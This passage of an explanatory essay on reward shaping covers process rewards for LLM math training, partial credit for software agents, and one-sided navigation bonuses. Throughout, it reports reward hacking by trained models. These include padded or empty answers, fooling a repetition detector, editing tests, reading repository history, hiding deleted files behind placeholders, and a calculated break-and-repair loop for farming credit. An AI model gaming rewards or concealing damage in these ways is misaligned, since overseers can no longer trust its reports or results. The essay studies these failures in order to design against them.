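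With this subtraction, a step earns more when the next one scores worse. But training credits each step with everything earned from that step onward, and the later scores cancel in that sum. From step 2 onward, for example, the sum is score₂, so step 2 gets credit only for its own score. A repeated step can still score well, but adding it no longer increases the credit for the steps before it.

The table gives accuracy on MATH. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most likely next word, and "sampled" means it picks at random according to its probabilities.

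| Reward during training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus summed scores (after one pass) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Plus Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both changes prevent the collapse, but the process reward model then improves accuracy only a little. Using Clip and Delta together raises accuracy by 0.9 points with greedy answers and 1.2 with sampled ones, compared with rewarding only correct answers. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, the combination usually scored slightly higher, though on Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct it lowered greedy accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%.

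### Valuing a solution by its weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the problem to adding up step rewards. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Each step up to and including that one receives its score as credit, and later steps get none. Repeating a step can't raise the lowest score, so padding a solution adds no credit.

One process reward model, trained on human judgements, gives incorrect steps negative scores, but using the sum of its scores as the reward still caused problems. In one training example, the three opening steps, which planned the solution, earned about 2.7 points in total, and the six steps that carried out the plan earned −0.2 because some contained errors. The language model would have earned more by stopping after the plan. Training on the sum taught it to discuss how to solve problems without solving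 them.

With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five sets of math problems was about 30%, below the 39.5% of the original model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

| Reward during training (PURE) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% |
| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
| Process scores only | 49.3% |
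| Process scores, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the five-point lead in the last row comes from one of the five sets, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5%, against 60.0% with correct answers only. On two other base models, the same combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score did not end reward hacking. Adding a step can never raise the minimum but may lower it, so very short solutions are safest. When Cheng and colleagues relied on process scores alone, the model eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the process reward model gave these replies high scores. In the main experiment, this began at training step 270. They explain that the process reward model scores each step based on the text before it, so it cannot account for the fact that no solution will follow. Rewarding correct answers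 on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

A third form of hacking came from how one version of the training method compared each solution with the average. At every step, it subtracted the other solutions' average score per step, so solutions with more steps lost more. The program used blank lines to tell steps apart, so the model learned to leave them out and write everything as one step.

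Repetition also returned in a run with doubled process rewards. At step 361, the model began producing long, highly repetitive solutions with correct final answers. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed four steps later. Cheng and colleagues tried using a program to detect repeated text and withhold the correctness reward from such solutions, but the model then learned to repeat itself in different words.

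In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that models can exploit averaged rewards in similar ways. One of their rewards depended partly on the fraction of steps that a process reward model marked correct, and their model learned to split simple operations into extra steps. A solution with one error in four steps scores 0.75 on that measure, but 16 extra steps marked correct raise the score to 19 out of 20, or 0.95. Under another reward, which divided each step's credit by the number of steps, the model put the entire solution into a single step.

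### Progress as a change in the chance of success

A different approach is to reward a step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) define progress as the chance after a step minus the chance before it. They estimate each chance by having a model finish the solution many times from the same point, then train a second model to predict these estimates.

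The table shows a constructed solution in which the model repeats itself, makes a mistake and corrects it.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful first step | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Same step repeated | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mistake | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Correction | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| Right answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.5** |

When each step's reward is the change in the chance of success, the rewards add up to the final chance minus the initial one, so repeating a step or taking a detour adds nothing to the total. This is a two-sided bonus with the chance of success as the potential.

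Setlur and colleagues rewarded a language model for its chance of success after each step, without subtracting the chance before it. The model learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating an easy problem leaves the chance of success high, so the step earned a high reward despite making almost no progress.

The model that finishes the solutions, called the *prover*, should not be the model in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates how much each step improves the trained model's chances of success, so rewarding the same quantity adds no information. The prover should also be neither too weak nor too strong, because a weak one fails and a strong one succeeds regardless of the steps it starts from.

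One way to adjust the prover's strength is to give a model several attempts and count a success if any is right. Suppose a step raises the chance of success in one attempt from 0.10 to 0.20. With four attempts, the chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step's value is easier to see. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 0.97 to almost 1. In tests where the scores guided a search for solutions, four attempts worked best.

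In reinforcement learning on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards raised accuracy by about seven percentage points over an outcome reward model and matched its accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The theorem on potential-based shaping does not strictly cover this method, because each step gets extra credit only for its own change, not for later ones. A mistake therefore loses points even if the model later corrects it.

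A reward based on the chance of success can still fail to penalize retreat. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of an earlier method, MRT, in *SHAPE*. As they describe it, MRT gives each part of a solution a bonus equal to the final result (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus the chance of success before that part. In the solution above, the mistake would receive 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 points instead of losing 0.5, and the correction would receive 0.8. They warn that a model could deliberately take poor routes to collect bonuses for recovering.

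This is the closest parallel to a robot that backs away from the door and returns. However, the main results do not suggest that models exploited the loophole heavily. Frequent detours should have made solutions longer, but across three base models, training with MRT produced solutions 14% to 24% shorter than training on correct answers alone did, with similar or slightly better accuracy.

Their own method, SHAPE, restores the subtraction:

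bonus = γ × (chance after) − (chance before)

Here γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the step gets longer. With γ = 0.95, repeating a step when the chance is 0.7 reduces the reward by 0.035 points, so padding is penalized rather than just unrewarded. Compared with training on correct answers alone, SHAPE raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 3.8 points and shortened solutions by 23% to 32%.

### Where the comparison with distance breaks down

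The chance of success can fall and recover, much as a robot's distance from the door can grow and shrink. Summed step scores fit this comparison less well. A model that repeats a correct line, like the football player that kept touching the ball, makes no backward move to penalize.

A written solution also never strictly returns to an earlier state, because each step makes the text longer, so the potential-based form alone doesn't stop a model from repeating steps for credit. Suppose the potential is the sum of all scores so far and γ is 1. The change in potential at each step is then that step's score, so the summed scores fit the formula. The harm comes from the potential left at the end, which grows with every step. If the potential is instead the true chance of success, it ends at 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, so it only increases the reward for a correct answer.

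Some measures of progress cannot fall. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) counts intermediate results, such as lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a larger one). A proved lemma remains available for the rest of the solution, and proving it again does not raise the count. There is therefore no retreat to penalize, but the paper notes that training directly on this measure can still produce a policy that is not the best at reaching correct answers.

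The other difference is that a simulator can measure the robot's exact distance from the door, while a process reward model only estimates the quality of a step. Rahman and colleagues saw a model end its answer with an unrelated problem it had already solved. Their reward model graded the added problem instead of the assigned one and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. They stopped this by accepting only solutions with a single final answer and nothing after it.

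Taking differences between scores limits what the model can gain from such an error, though it would not correct the error. If the estimate lies between 0 and 1, a false score at the end adds at most 1 to the total reward, whereas summing the scores can reward the same error at every step.

Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models often work better than outcome reward models for choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. One likely reason is that a model in training has thousands of chances to find steps that the reward model wrongly rewards and learn to repeat them.

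Designers can avoid a learned judge by having the model finish the solution several times from each point and checking the answers, as SHAPE does. The resulting estimates of the chance of success are noisy. With eight attempts per point and a true chance of 0.5, a useless step will typically appear to raise or lower the chance by about 0.25, though such errors average out over many solutions. The method also needs problems with known answers and many attempts from the same point. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that physical robots can't use it because they can't return to an earlier state at will. A language model can restart from the middle of a solution using only the text so far.

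## Software agents paid for partly finished work

A software agent is a language model that uses commands to read and edit files, run tests and submit its work. One task can take dozens of commands, but the usual reward depends only on whether the submitted work passes every test. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a fundamental challenge, because a single pass or fail at the end doesn't show which actions mattered. It suggests partial credit, such as a reward for passing some of the tests. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that without partial credit, agents that had made real progress on a task got no reward, the average reward fell during training, and the training eventually collapsed.

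### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Many software agents learn by group-relative training. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are zero, so the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G.

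| Chance of success per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 3% | 78% | 61% | 48% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 79% |

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model with 24 attempts per task. Before training, the model solved about 3% of the tasks. The table understates the waste in a case like this because 3% is an average. The model solves some tasks fairly often and never solves others, so every group of attempts at those others fails.

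Even when one attempt in the group succeeds, the failed attempts all get the same negative advantage, whether they nearly succeeded or achieved nothing.

### A progress score computed from the agent's files

TEV includes 1,170 practice tasks. For each one, a program generates a complete, correct answer, turns it into files and then damages the files in known ways. In one task, the agent gets six months of messy retail data and has to build a clean database and two summary reports. Because the program has the correct result for every stage, it can score the agent's files after each command without a learned judge.

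The progress score runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum of the scores for each part of the job. The retail task has nine parts, including the database structure, the sales records, the links between tables and the final summary. No part can score higher than the weakest part it depends on, so an agent can't get credit for a tidy summary of wrong data. For example, if the sales records are half right and the links built on them look 90% right, the links count as only half right.

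Hu and colleagues also check each task before using it. Fourteen ways of cheating, such as submitting empty files or copies of the input, must all score zero, and the score must fall when someone damages finished work.

After each command, the agent earns

0.25 × (score after − score before)

and it earns 1 more point if it submits work that passes the final check. This is a two-sided bonus with the progress score as the potential. In the retail task, a database with every table partly loaded scores 0.26, and one with its structure and sales records complete scores 0.69. Getting from the first to the second earns 0.1075 points, and overwriting the better database with the earlier one loses 0.1075. There is no discounting, so the partial credit for an attempt always adds up to 0.25 times its final score.

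Hu and colleagues tested the score on 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the retail task. None of the 192 attempts passed, so a reward given only for passing would have given the agent nothing to learn from, but the progress scores differed within every group.

### Why the final score stays in the reward

The theorem on potential-based shaping requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode. The last step would then take back all the partial credit, and every failed attempt would again earn zero. Hu and colleagues therefore deliberately keep the final score and give up the theorem's guarantee.

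Passing attempts still score higher than failing ones. A pass earns 1.25 points and a failure earns at most 0.25, so the agent can't gain by giving up a guaranteed pass for partial credit.

But the ranking of policies that only sometimes pass can change. Suppose one policy passes 20% of the time and its failures score 0.05 on average, while another passes only 10% of the time but its failures average 0.9.

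| Policy | From passing | From failures | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 20%, failures score 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.260 |
| Passes 10%, failures score 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.203 | 0.328 |

The reward favours the policy that passes half as often. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only if the difference between the two pass rates is less than

0.25 × (1 − lower pass rate) / 1.25

This is at most 20 percentage points, and it is 18 points when the lower rate is 10%. The bound is reassuring for tasks that an agent usually solves. It offers little protection on the hardest tasks, which the method is meant for, because both policies may pass them less than a fifth of the time. Hu and colleagues answer that they report strict pass rates, so any harm from the changed objective would show up in their results.

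### What the comparisons found

Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, with three rewards and tested it five times on each of 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a separate benchmark. All three rewards included the point for passing.

| Reward during training | Average test score | Best score in five attempts | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
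| None (original model) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 6% | – |
| Passing only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 6% | 16.7 |
| Plus the progress score at every step | 0.29 | 0.35 | 6% | 9.7 |
| Plus the change in progress score | 0.29 | 0.40 | 11% | 9.0 |

Training on passes alone produced no improvement and took nearly twice as much computing time per step. Each step presumably took longer because the program discards groups whose rewards are all the same and generates replacements.

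The case for rewarding the change in score rather than the score itself is weaker. Both versions gave the same average score, and on 18 tasks the difference between 6% and 11% is one task. The two versions also assigned credit differently. With the change in score, each action got credit for all later rewards, while with the score itself it got credit only for the reward immediately after it.

Hu and colleagues report that agents rewarded with the score itself produced longer attempts and more often ran out of space before submitting, although the paper gives no figures for this. This reward encourages longer attempts because an agent whose files score 0.69 receives another 0.69 after every command, even one that changes nothing. The language model that opened every answer by rephrasing the problem had a reward with the same flaw.

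The method also worked on the 27-billion-parameter model. Training raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts from 17% to 28%, the same share as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those two models were still more reliable, solving 28% of the tasks on an average attempt, compared with 16% for the trained model.

### If only increases earned reward

A designer might change only one thing in TEV, rewarding increases in the progress score without penalising decreases. This could encourage an agent to reorganise its work even if its score drops temporarily. The table follows an agent that reaches a score of 0.69, damages its database and then restores it.

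| Action | Score before | Score after | TEV | Only increases paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly load every table | 0 | 0.26 | +0.065 | +0.065 |
| Complete the sales records | 0.26 | 0.69 | +0.1075 | +0.1075 |
| Put the earlier database back | 0.69 | 0.26 | −0.1075 | 0 |
| Restore the better one | 0.26 | 0.69 | +0.1075 | +0.1075 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.1725** | **+0.28** |

Each further loop earns another 0.1075 points. After ten loops the agent has 1.2475 points, just short of the 1.25 for an honest pass. An eleventh loop brings the total to 1.355, with the task still unfinished.

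This is a calculation, not an observed result. Hu and colleagues did not train an agent with this reward.

The loops would fit easily into an attempt, though. An agent that keeps copies of both databases can switch between them with one command, so eleven loops take 22 of the 64 commands TEV allows. If the agent needed 20 commands to reach 0.69, it could use the other 44 for 22 loops and collect about 2.5 points, twice the reward for passing.

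An agent would earn more by doing more drastic damage. One that finishes the whole job, then repeatedly deletes its output and restores it from a copy, earns 0.25 points per loop and can still submit the finished work at the end. A larger reward for passing would therefore not stop the loops, because the agent can collect that reward too.

An agent could also find this exploit by accident, because software agents sometimes overwrite good work unintentionally and then repair it. Suppose eight attempts all end at 0.69 and one of them included such a mistake. If only increases earn reward, that attempt gets 0.28 points and the others get 0.1725 each, so group-relative training makes that attempt's actions more likely, including the overwrite. Under TEV's actual reward, all eight attempts earn the same amount.

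### Charging for broken tests

In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train agents to repair bugs in existing programs. They designed their reward to prevent this exploit, in which an agent deliberately breaks a program and then repairs it. They don't report that an agent did this.

Their potential has a small part for finding the relevant files and a larger one for tests:

share of failing tests now fixed − 0.1 if any working test has broken − 0.5 × share of working tests broken

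The fixed 0.1 penalty matters because a program may have a hundred times as many passing tests as failing ones, so without it, breaking a passing test would barely reduce the reward. If the agent gets the test passing again, it regains exactly what it lost.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, agents trained with this reward solved 63.8% and took 82 turns on average. Without any partial credit, they solved 59.4% and took 116 turns. When only the credit for tests was removed, they solved 60.7% and took 96 turns. Partial credit made these agents more successful and faster, whereas paying the score itself made TEV's agents slower.

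For a second kind of task, writing a whole program from a specification, Cui and colleagues count passing tests and limit how much one step can change the reward. A step can gain credit for at most three tests and lose credit for at most six. Under these limits, an agent can gain reward by breaking tests and then repairing them. If it breaks 12 tests in one step, it loses credit for only six. If it then repairs them three at a time, it gains credit for all 12. At 0.1 points per test, the net gain is 0.6 points.

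The way the method assigns credit would probably keep the agent from learning to do this. An action gets full credit for its own reward but only a fifth of the value of later rewards, and that share shrinks by a tenth with every step of delay. The step that breaks the tests loses 0.6 points and gets back only about 0.19 from the four repairs. Even an endless series of such repairs would return no more than 0.54, so breaking the tests is always a net loss. Cui and colleagues also merge consecutive edits to the same files and score only their net effect, which removes the simplest versions of the loop.

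TEV lacks this protection because it gives each action credit for everything that follows. If only increases earned reward, the command that damages the database would get full credit for the later repair.

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses a simpler rule. A model gets a faulty program and earns 1 point if its repair makes a given test pass without breaking any test that already passed, and 0 otherwise. This works for a single repair because the program is already broken when the model receives it. If an agent could make many edits in one episode under the same rule, it could break a test without penalty and then earn a point for making it pass again.

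### Points for activity

All these rewards depend on the state of the work. A designer can more easily reward actions that usually accompany progress, such as editing a file or running the tests. But penalizing retreat wouldn't stop an agent from running the tests repeatedly to collect the reward, just as it wouldn't have stopped the football player that kept touching the ball.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 software problems. In the first run, only passing the tests earned reward, and within about 30 training steps the model's outputs had shrunk to around four tokens (words or pieces of words). Later runs added points for editing files, running commands and producing changes to the code. Attempts in the same group then earned different rewards, which gave the model something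 to learn from, and after further changes to the training method a run stayed stable for 146 steps. But only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Verma concludes that the points taught the model to look busy instead of fixing the software.

I find the first half of that conclusion more convincing than the second. The average reward in the last run fell from about 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end, but it should have risen if the model had been learning to collect points for activity. The figures look more like those of a model that stopped learning altogether. Verma lists other possible reasons for that, including the model's size and the small number of problems.

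Agents could still fake progress, and other designers have taken precautions. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives an agent 0.1 points for each stage its program completes, such as loading the data or training a model. The training system detects a completed stage by looking for a printed message. A separate copy of the language model adds the print statements to the agent's program, because an agent that wrote them itself could print "loaded data" without loading any.

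*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) deals with a case closer to breaking and repairing. One of its rewards requires the agent to fix a problem and try again several times, as judged by a language model. An agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command repeatedly without fixing anything. To counter this, the paper uses a second reward, calculated by ordinary programs, that subtracts a point for a step with needless repetition and never adds one.

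### Whether agents have broken their work for credit

No published report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a software agent that broke its own work and then repaired it to earn partial credit.

Reports of other kinds of cheating are common. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists six ways in which rewards went wrong while its developers were training coding agents. The agents caused three of them, and none of the six involved breaking and restoring work. Before the developers added defences, agents read the project's history, where they could find the solution, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. They edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and downloaded the official fix in 1.9%.

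*Tmax* (2026) describes the nearest case. An agent assigned to extract figures from financial documents accidentally deleted the originals. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. The agent was trying to hide the damage from the final check rather than earn credit for repairing it, and it scored zero.

Some models break programs because their designers ask them to. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues train one model to alternate between creating bugs and fixing them, so that it produces its own practice problems. Those bugs are part of the task, whereas an agent that breaks a customer's program to earn credit is damaging the work it was supposed to do.

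The lack of reports is weak evidence about whether agents would learn the exploit. An agent rewarded only for the finished result gains nothing by breaking its work halfway through, and TEV and *SWE-MILE* penalized damage from the start. To find out, someone would have to train a capable agent with one-sided partial credit and record how often it damages work that it later restores.

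## One-sided bonuses that cannot be farmed

A software agent can damage a file and restore it as often as it likes, so a bonus that rewards progress without penalizing retreat would be risky there. In other tasks such a bonus is harmless, either because the agent can't get credit for the same progress twice or because repeating it loses more reward than it gains.

### Progress that cannot be undone

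*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) explains a bonus for irreversible progress using the example of a robot collecting flags. The robot has to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one, and it keeps each flag it picks up.

They represent the task as an *automaton*, a list of the stages a task can be in and the events that lead from one stage to another. Each stage has a distance from completion:

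| Stage | Distance from completion |
|---|---|
| No flags yet | 2 |
| Orange flag only | 1 |
| Blue flag only | 1 |
| Both flags | 0 |
| Yellow flag touched | 15 |

When the robot enters a new stage, it earns max(0, distance before − distance after), but only if no sequence of events leads back to the old stage. The last stage is assigned a large distance because the robot can no longer complete the task there. Each flag earns one point, so the total can't exceed 2, however much the robot wanders.

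The condition about leading back matters in other tasks. Suppose the robot has to press a button and go through a door on the next step, before the door locks again. Pressing the button brings the robot one stage closer, and hesitating takes it back. If each press earned a point, the robot could keep pressing the button and collecting points without ever going through the door. Under the rule of Kwon and colleagues, only going through the door earns a point. This prevents farming, but it gives the robot no help in finding the button.

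Even a bonus that the robot can't farm may reward the wrong outcome. In the flag example, the robot can reach the blue flag in 10 steps, but then has no time to collect the orange one before the 25-step limit. If it gets the orange flag first, in 16 steps, it needs only four more to reach the blue one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the blue flag alone is worth 0.39 points and both flags are worth 0.34, so the robot scores higher by leaving the task half finished.

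Adding a penalty for every step spent in the same stage made matters worse. With the penalty, the best of the three plans compared was to walk straight to the yellow flag, five steps away, because that ended the episode and the penalties soonest.

Their solution is to change the distances during training. If the agent completes the task too rarely, the program adds a large number to the distance of every stage that is no closer to completion than the best one reached so far, so getting past that point earns much more. If it adds 100, the second flag is worth 101 points instead of 1, and collecting both flags is worth 13.85, compared with 0.39 for the blue flag alone.

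Kwon and colleagues tested this adaptive version on four simulated tasks: office deliveries, a taxi, touching coloured balls in order and a running robot. They compared it with methods that also track the stage of a task but use potential-based shaping. Over ten runs per method, the adaptive version generally learned faster and completed the task more often.

The difference was clearest when part of the task was impossible, for example because the agent couldn't enter the office. The older methods failed to learn effectively in these cases. Kwon and colleagues explain that these methods gave the same potential to an episode that ended with a completed subgoal and one that ended in a collision. The adaptive version still rewarded the agent for the parts it could do.

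In the office task with unreliable movement, two of the older methods did better. Kwon and colleagues suspect that their agent settled on the nearest coffee, which left it with a longer route to the mail and the office.

### Paying only for a new record

Most movement can be undone, so a designer who wants free retreat in a building or a video game needs another safeguard. A *best-so-far bonus* rewards the agent only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been before in the episode:

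bonus = max(0, closest distance so far − distance now)

In this example, a robot starts five metres from a door, advances two metres, retreats two and then advances three.

| Step | Distance after | One-sided bonus | Best-so-far bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | +1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **+5** | **+3** |

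Each best-so-far bonus equals the drop in the closest distance reached so far. That distance never rises, so the bonuses add up to the starting distance minus the closest distance reached. Their total can't exceed the starting distance, which is five points here.

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which the player runs mostly to the right, using a one-sided bonus that cannot be farmed. Their benchmark's own score is two-sided, rising as the player moves right and falling as the player moves left. It reaches 9,000 points at the end of a level, with up to 1,000 more for finishing quickly.

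This score is a problem for training because the player often has to go left for a long time. In one level, an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to go back around an obstacle and return to the same score.

A two-sided bonus refunds its penalty when the agent returns, which is good enough for a robot arm going around a pillar. On a long detour, discounting shrinks the refund. The Sonic agents choose an action about 15 times a second, so a 20-second detour takes 300 actions. Suppose the agent moves left for 150 actions and right for 150, gaining or losing one point each time, and then runs right forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Nichol and colleagues used for one of their learning methods, the returns are:

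| Bonus | Stop at the obstacle | Take the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 0 | −55.7 |
| Best-so-far | 0 | +4.9 |

With the two-sided bonus, the agent does best by standing at the obstacle until time runs out. The best-so-far bonus makes the detour worthwhile, but only slightly, because the reward for it is so far away.

Nichol and colleagues report that the best-so-far bonus improved performance considerably, but give no figure. They kept the two-sided score for testing, so an agent couldn't score well by reaching a distant point and then running back. Their best agents averaged about 3,100 points on unfamiliar levels, compared with 7,400 for people. Nichol and colleagues also point out that the bonus doesn't indicate when or how to go back. At the obstacle, no available move earns anything, so the agent has to find the detour by chance.

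*ProcTHOR* (2022) uses the same kind of bonus to train agents to find objects, such as a bed, in 10,000 computer-generated houses. An agent earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the object than its previous closest distance, plus 10 points for success, and loses 0.01 points per step. Because the bonus uses straight-line distance, it matters that it doesn't penalise moving away. An agent separated from the bed by a wall may have to walk away from it to find the door.

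But the wall also leaves part of the route without guidance. If the agent comes within 1.5 metres of the bed on the wrong side of the wall, it has already collected nearly all the bonus. The walk around to the bedroom then earns nothing until the agent is closer than 1.5 metres. A two-sided bonus based on the shortest walkable route would reward every step of that walk.

The size of the bonus for each record also matters. *Object Memory Transformer for Object Goal Navigation* (2022) measures progress by how much of the camera's view the target fills. Whenever this share reaches a new high for the episode, the agent earns the whole share, not just the increase. An agent that raises it from 0 to 40% in four equal jumps earns 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1 point. If it takes 20 equal jumps, it earns 4.2 points, nearly as much as the 5 points for finding the object. So although the agent can't earn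 anything by going back and forth, it can earn more by approaching slowly.

*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) instead limits repeated rewards by location. The agent moves between street panoramas and reaches its goal when it is within 100 metres. Starting 200 metres away, each panorama gives the agent a share of the goal reward that is larger the closer the panorama is to the goal. At 150 metres, the share is half.

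Each panorama gives a bonus only once, and only if the agent is getting closer to the goal, so the agent can't collect more by circling nearby. The maximum total bonus therefore depends on how many panoramas the agent can visit, and the paper notes that a longer route can earn slightly more than a shorter one. The paper reports only the rewards for reaching the goal, so the bonuses don't inflate its results.

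### When the agent cannot see its own record

A best-so-far bonus depends on the past as well as the latest step. Sonic agents see only the screen. If an agent runs across a bridge, goes back and crosses it again, it sees the same picture and presses the same button both times, but earns points only the first time.

An agent that can't tell a first crossing from a repeat learns a value between the two. It underestimates the value of new ground and overestimates the value of ground it has already covered. It may even go back for points that are no longer available, although its estimate falls each time it does.

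The agent in *ProcTHOR* has a memory of earlier images and actions, so it can partly work out whether it has been closer before. A simpler remedy is to give the agent its closest distance so far as an extra input during training.

*Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) provides some indirect evidence that it helps to give agents a record of their best result. Its agents divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, and they may reverse earlier moves. Without additional observations to guide them, including that record, they did worse than an older method. The experiment removed these observations together, so it doesn't show how much the record contributes on its own.

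### Running costs larger than the bonus

An agent can also be free to repeat its progress as often as it likes if every repetition loses points. The reward in *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* works this way. The agent steers a moving object towards a goal, and its reward for a step of approach is

bonus − 0.1 − d/566

where d is the distance to the goal and the bonus is at most 0.10. Even the best possible step therefore earns −d/566, which is negative everywhere outside the goal. A step of retreat earns −0.1 − d/566.

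Since every step loses points, every cycle does too, whatever its length, the discount factor or the speed of retreat.

With a constant loss, the agent may learn to end the episode by failing. Reaching the goal earns no points and only stops the losses, which leaving the training area would also do. Ignoring discounting, an agent that starts 300 units from the goal loses about 18 points if it goes there at full power. It loses about the same on its way out if the nearest edge is 100 units away. A further penalty of 10 points for leaving makes the goal the better choice.

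The trained agent reached the goal from every tested starting point inside the training area, so the bonus did no serious harm. The study measures how far people can trust such an agent. It doesn't test the reward without the bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus was useful.

### One-time and repeated milestone bonuses

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* shows how much harm a small repeated bonus can do. In the study, a language model wrote reward functions for a grid world in which an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

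A one-time bonus for picking up the key doesn't have this problem. The program records that it has given the bonus and doesn't give it again during the episode, even if the agent drops the key and picks it up again. The researchers later advised the language model in its instructions to avoid repeated rewards and prefer one-time milestones.

In one example, the language model revised its reward function after seeing the results of short training runs:

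| Version | Main features | Success |
|---|---|---|
| First | One-time bonuses for the key and the door, plus 0.01 per step for holding the key | 29% |
| Second | No bonus for holding the key; a new bonus for getting farther right than before | 67% |
| Third | Larger one-time bonuses and more rewards for exploring | 78% |
| Final | One-time bonuses and a penalty for staying still too long; no rewards for exploring | 99% |

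In the first version, an agent that held the key for 100 steps earned 1 point, compared with 0.25 for opening the door. Removing that bonus probably helped, but each revision changed several things at once. The final figure also comes from a much longer training run, so the extra training may explain part of the last improvement.

### What a capped bonus can still change

A cap on the total bonus also limits the harm it can do. If an agent can never earn more than B points from the bonus, a policy that is more than B points better under the base reward is still better with the bonus. When the difference is smaller, the bonus can make the worse policy score higher.

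This can happen even when two policies collect exactly the same bonus, because discounting makes the bonus worth more when it is collected sooner. Suppose a door is 20 metres away in a straight line and reaching it earns 10 points. The agent moves one metre per step and earns a best-so-far bonus of one point for each metre it gets closer than its previous best. The discount factor is 0.99.

One route circles the door at a distance of 20 metres for 20 steps and then goes straight to it. The other goes straight towards the door for 15 metres, reaches a wall and takes 35 more steps to get around it before the last five metres.

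| Route | Steps | Base reward | Bonus | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around first | 40 | 6.8 | 14.9 | 21.7 |
| Straight to the wall | 55 | 5.8 | 17.0 | 22.8 |

The agent earns 20 points of bonus on either route before discounting, but on the longer route it earns most of them early. It therefore does better on the longer route, despite the 15 extra steps.

A designer can keep retreat free and avoid this problem by using minus the closest distance so far as a potential. The bonus then becomes

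closest distance before the step − γ × closest distance after the step

with the potential set to zero when the episode ends. Over an episode, the shaping terms cancel as they do in the original proof, so both routes gain the same 20 points after discounting and the shorter one stays ahead. Walking away from the door still costs nothing, because it doesn't change the closest distance.
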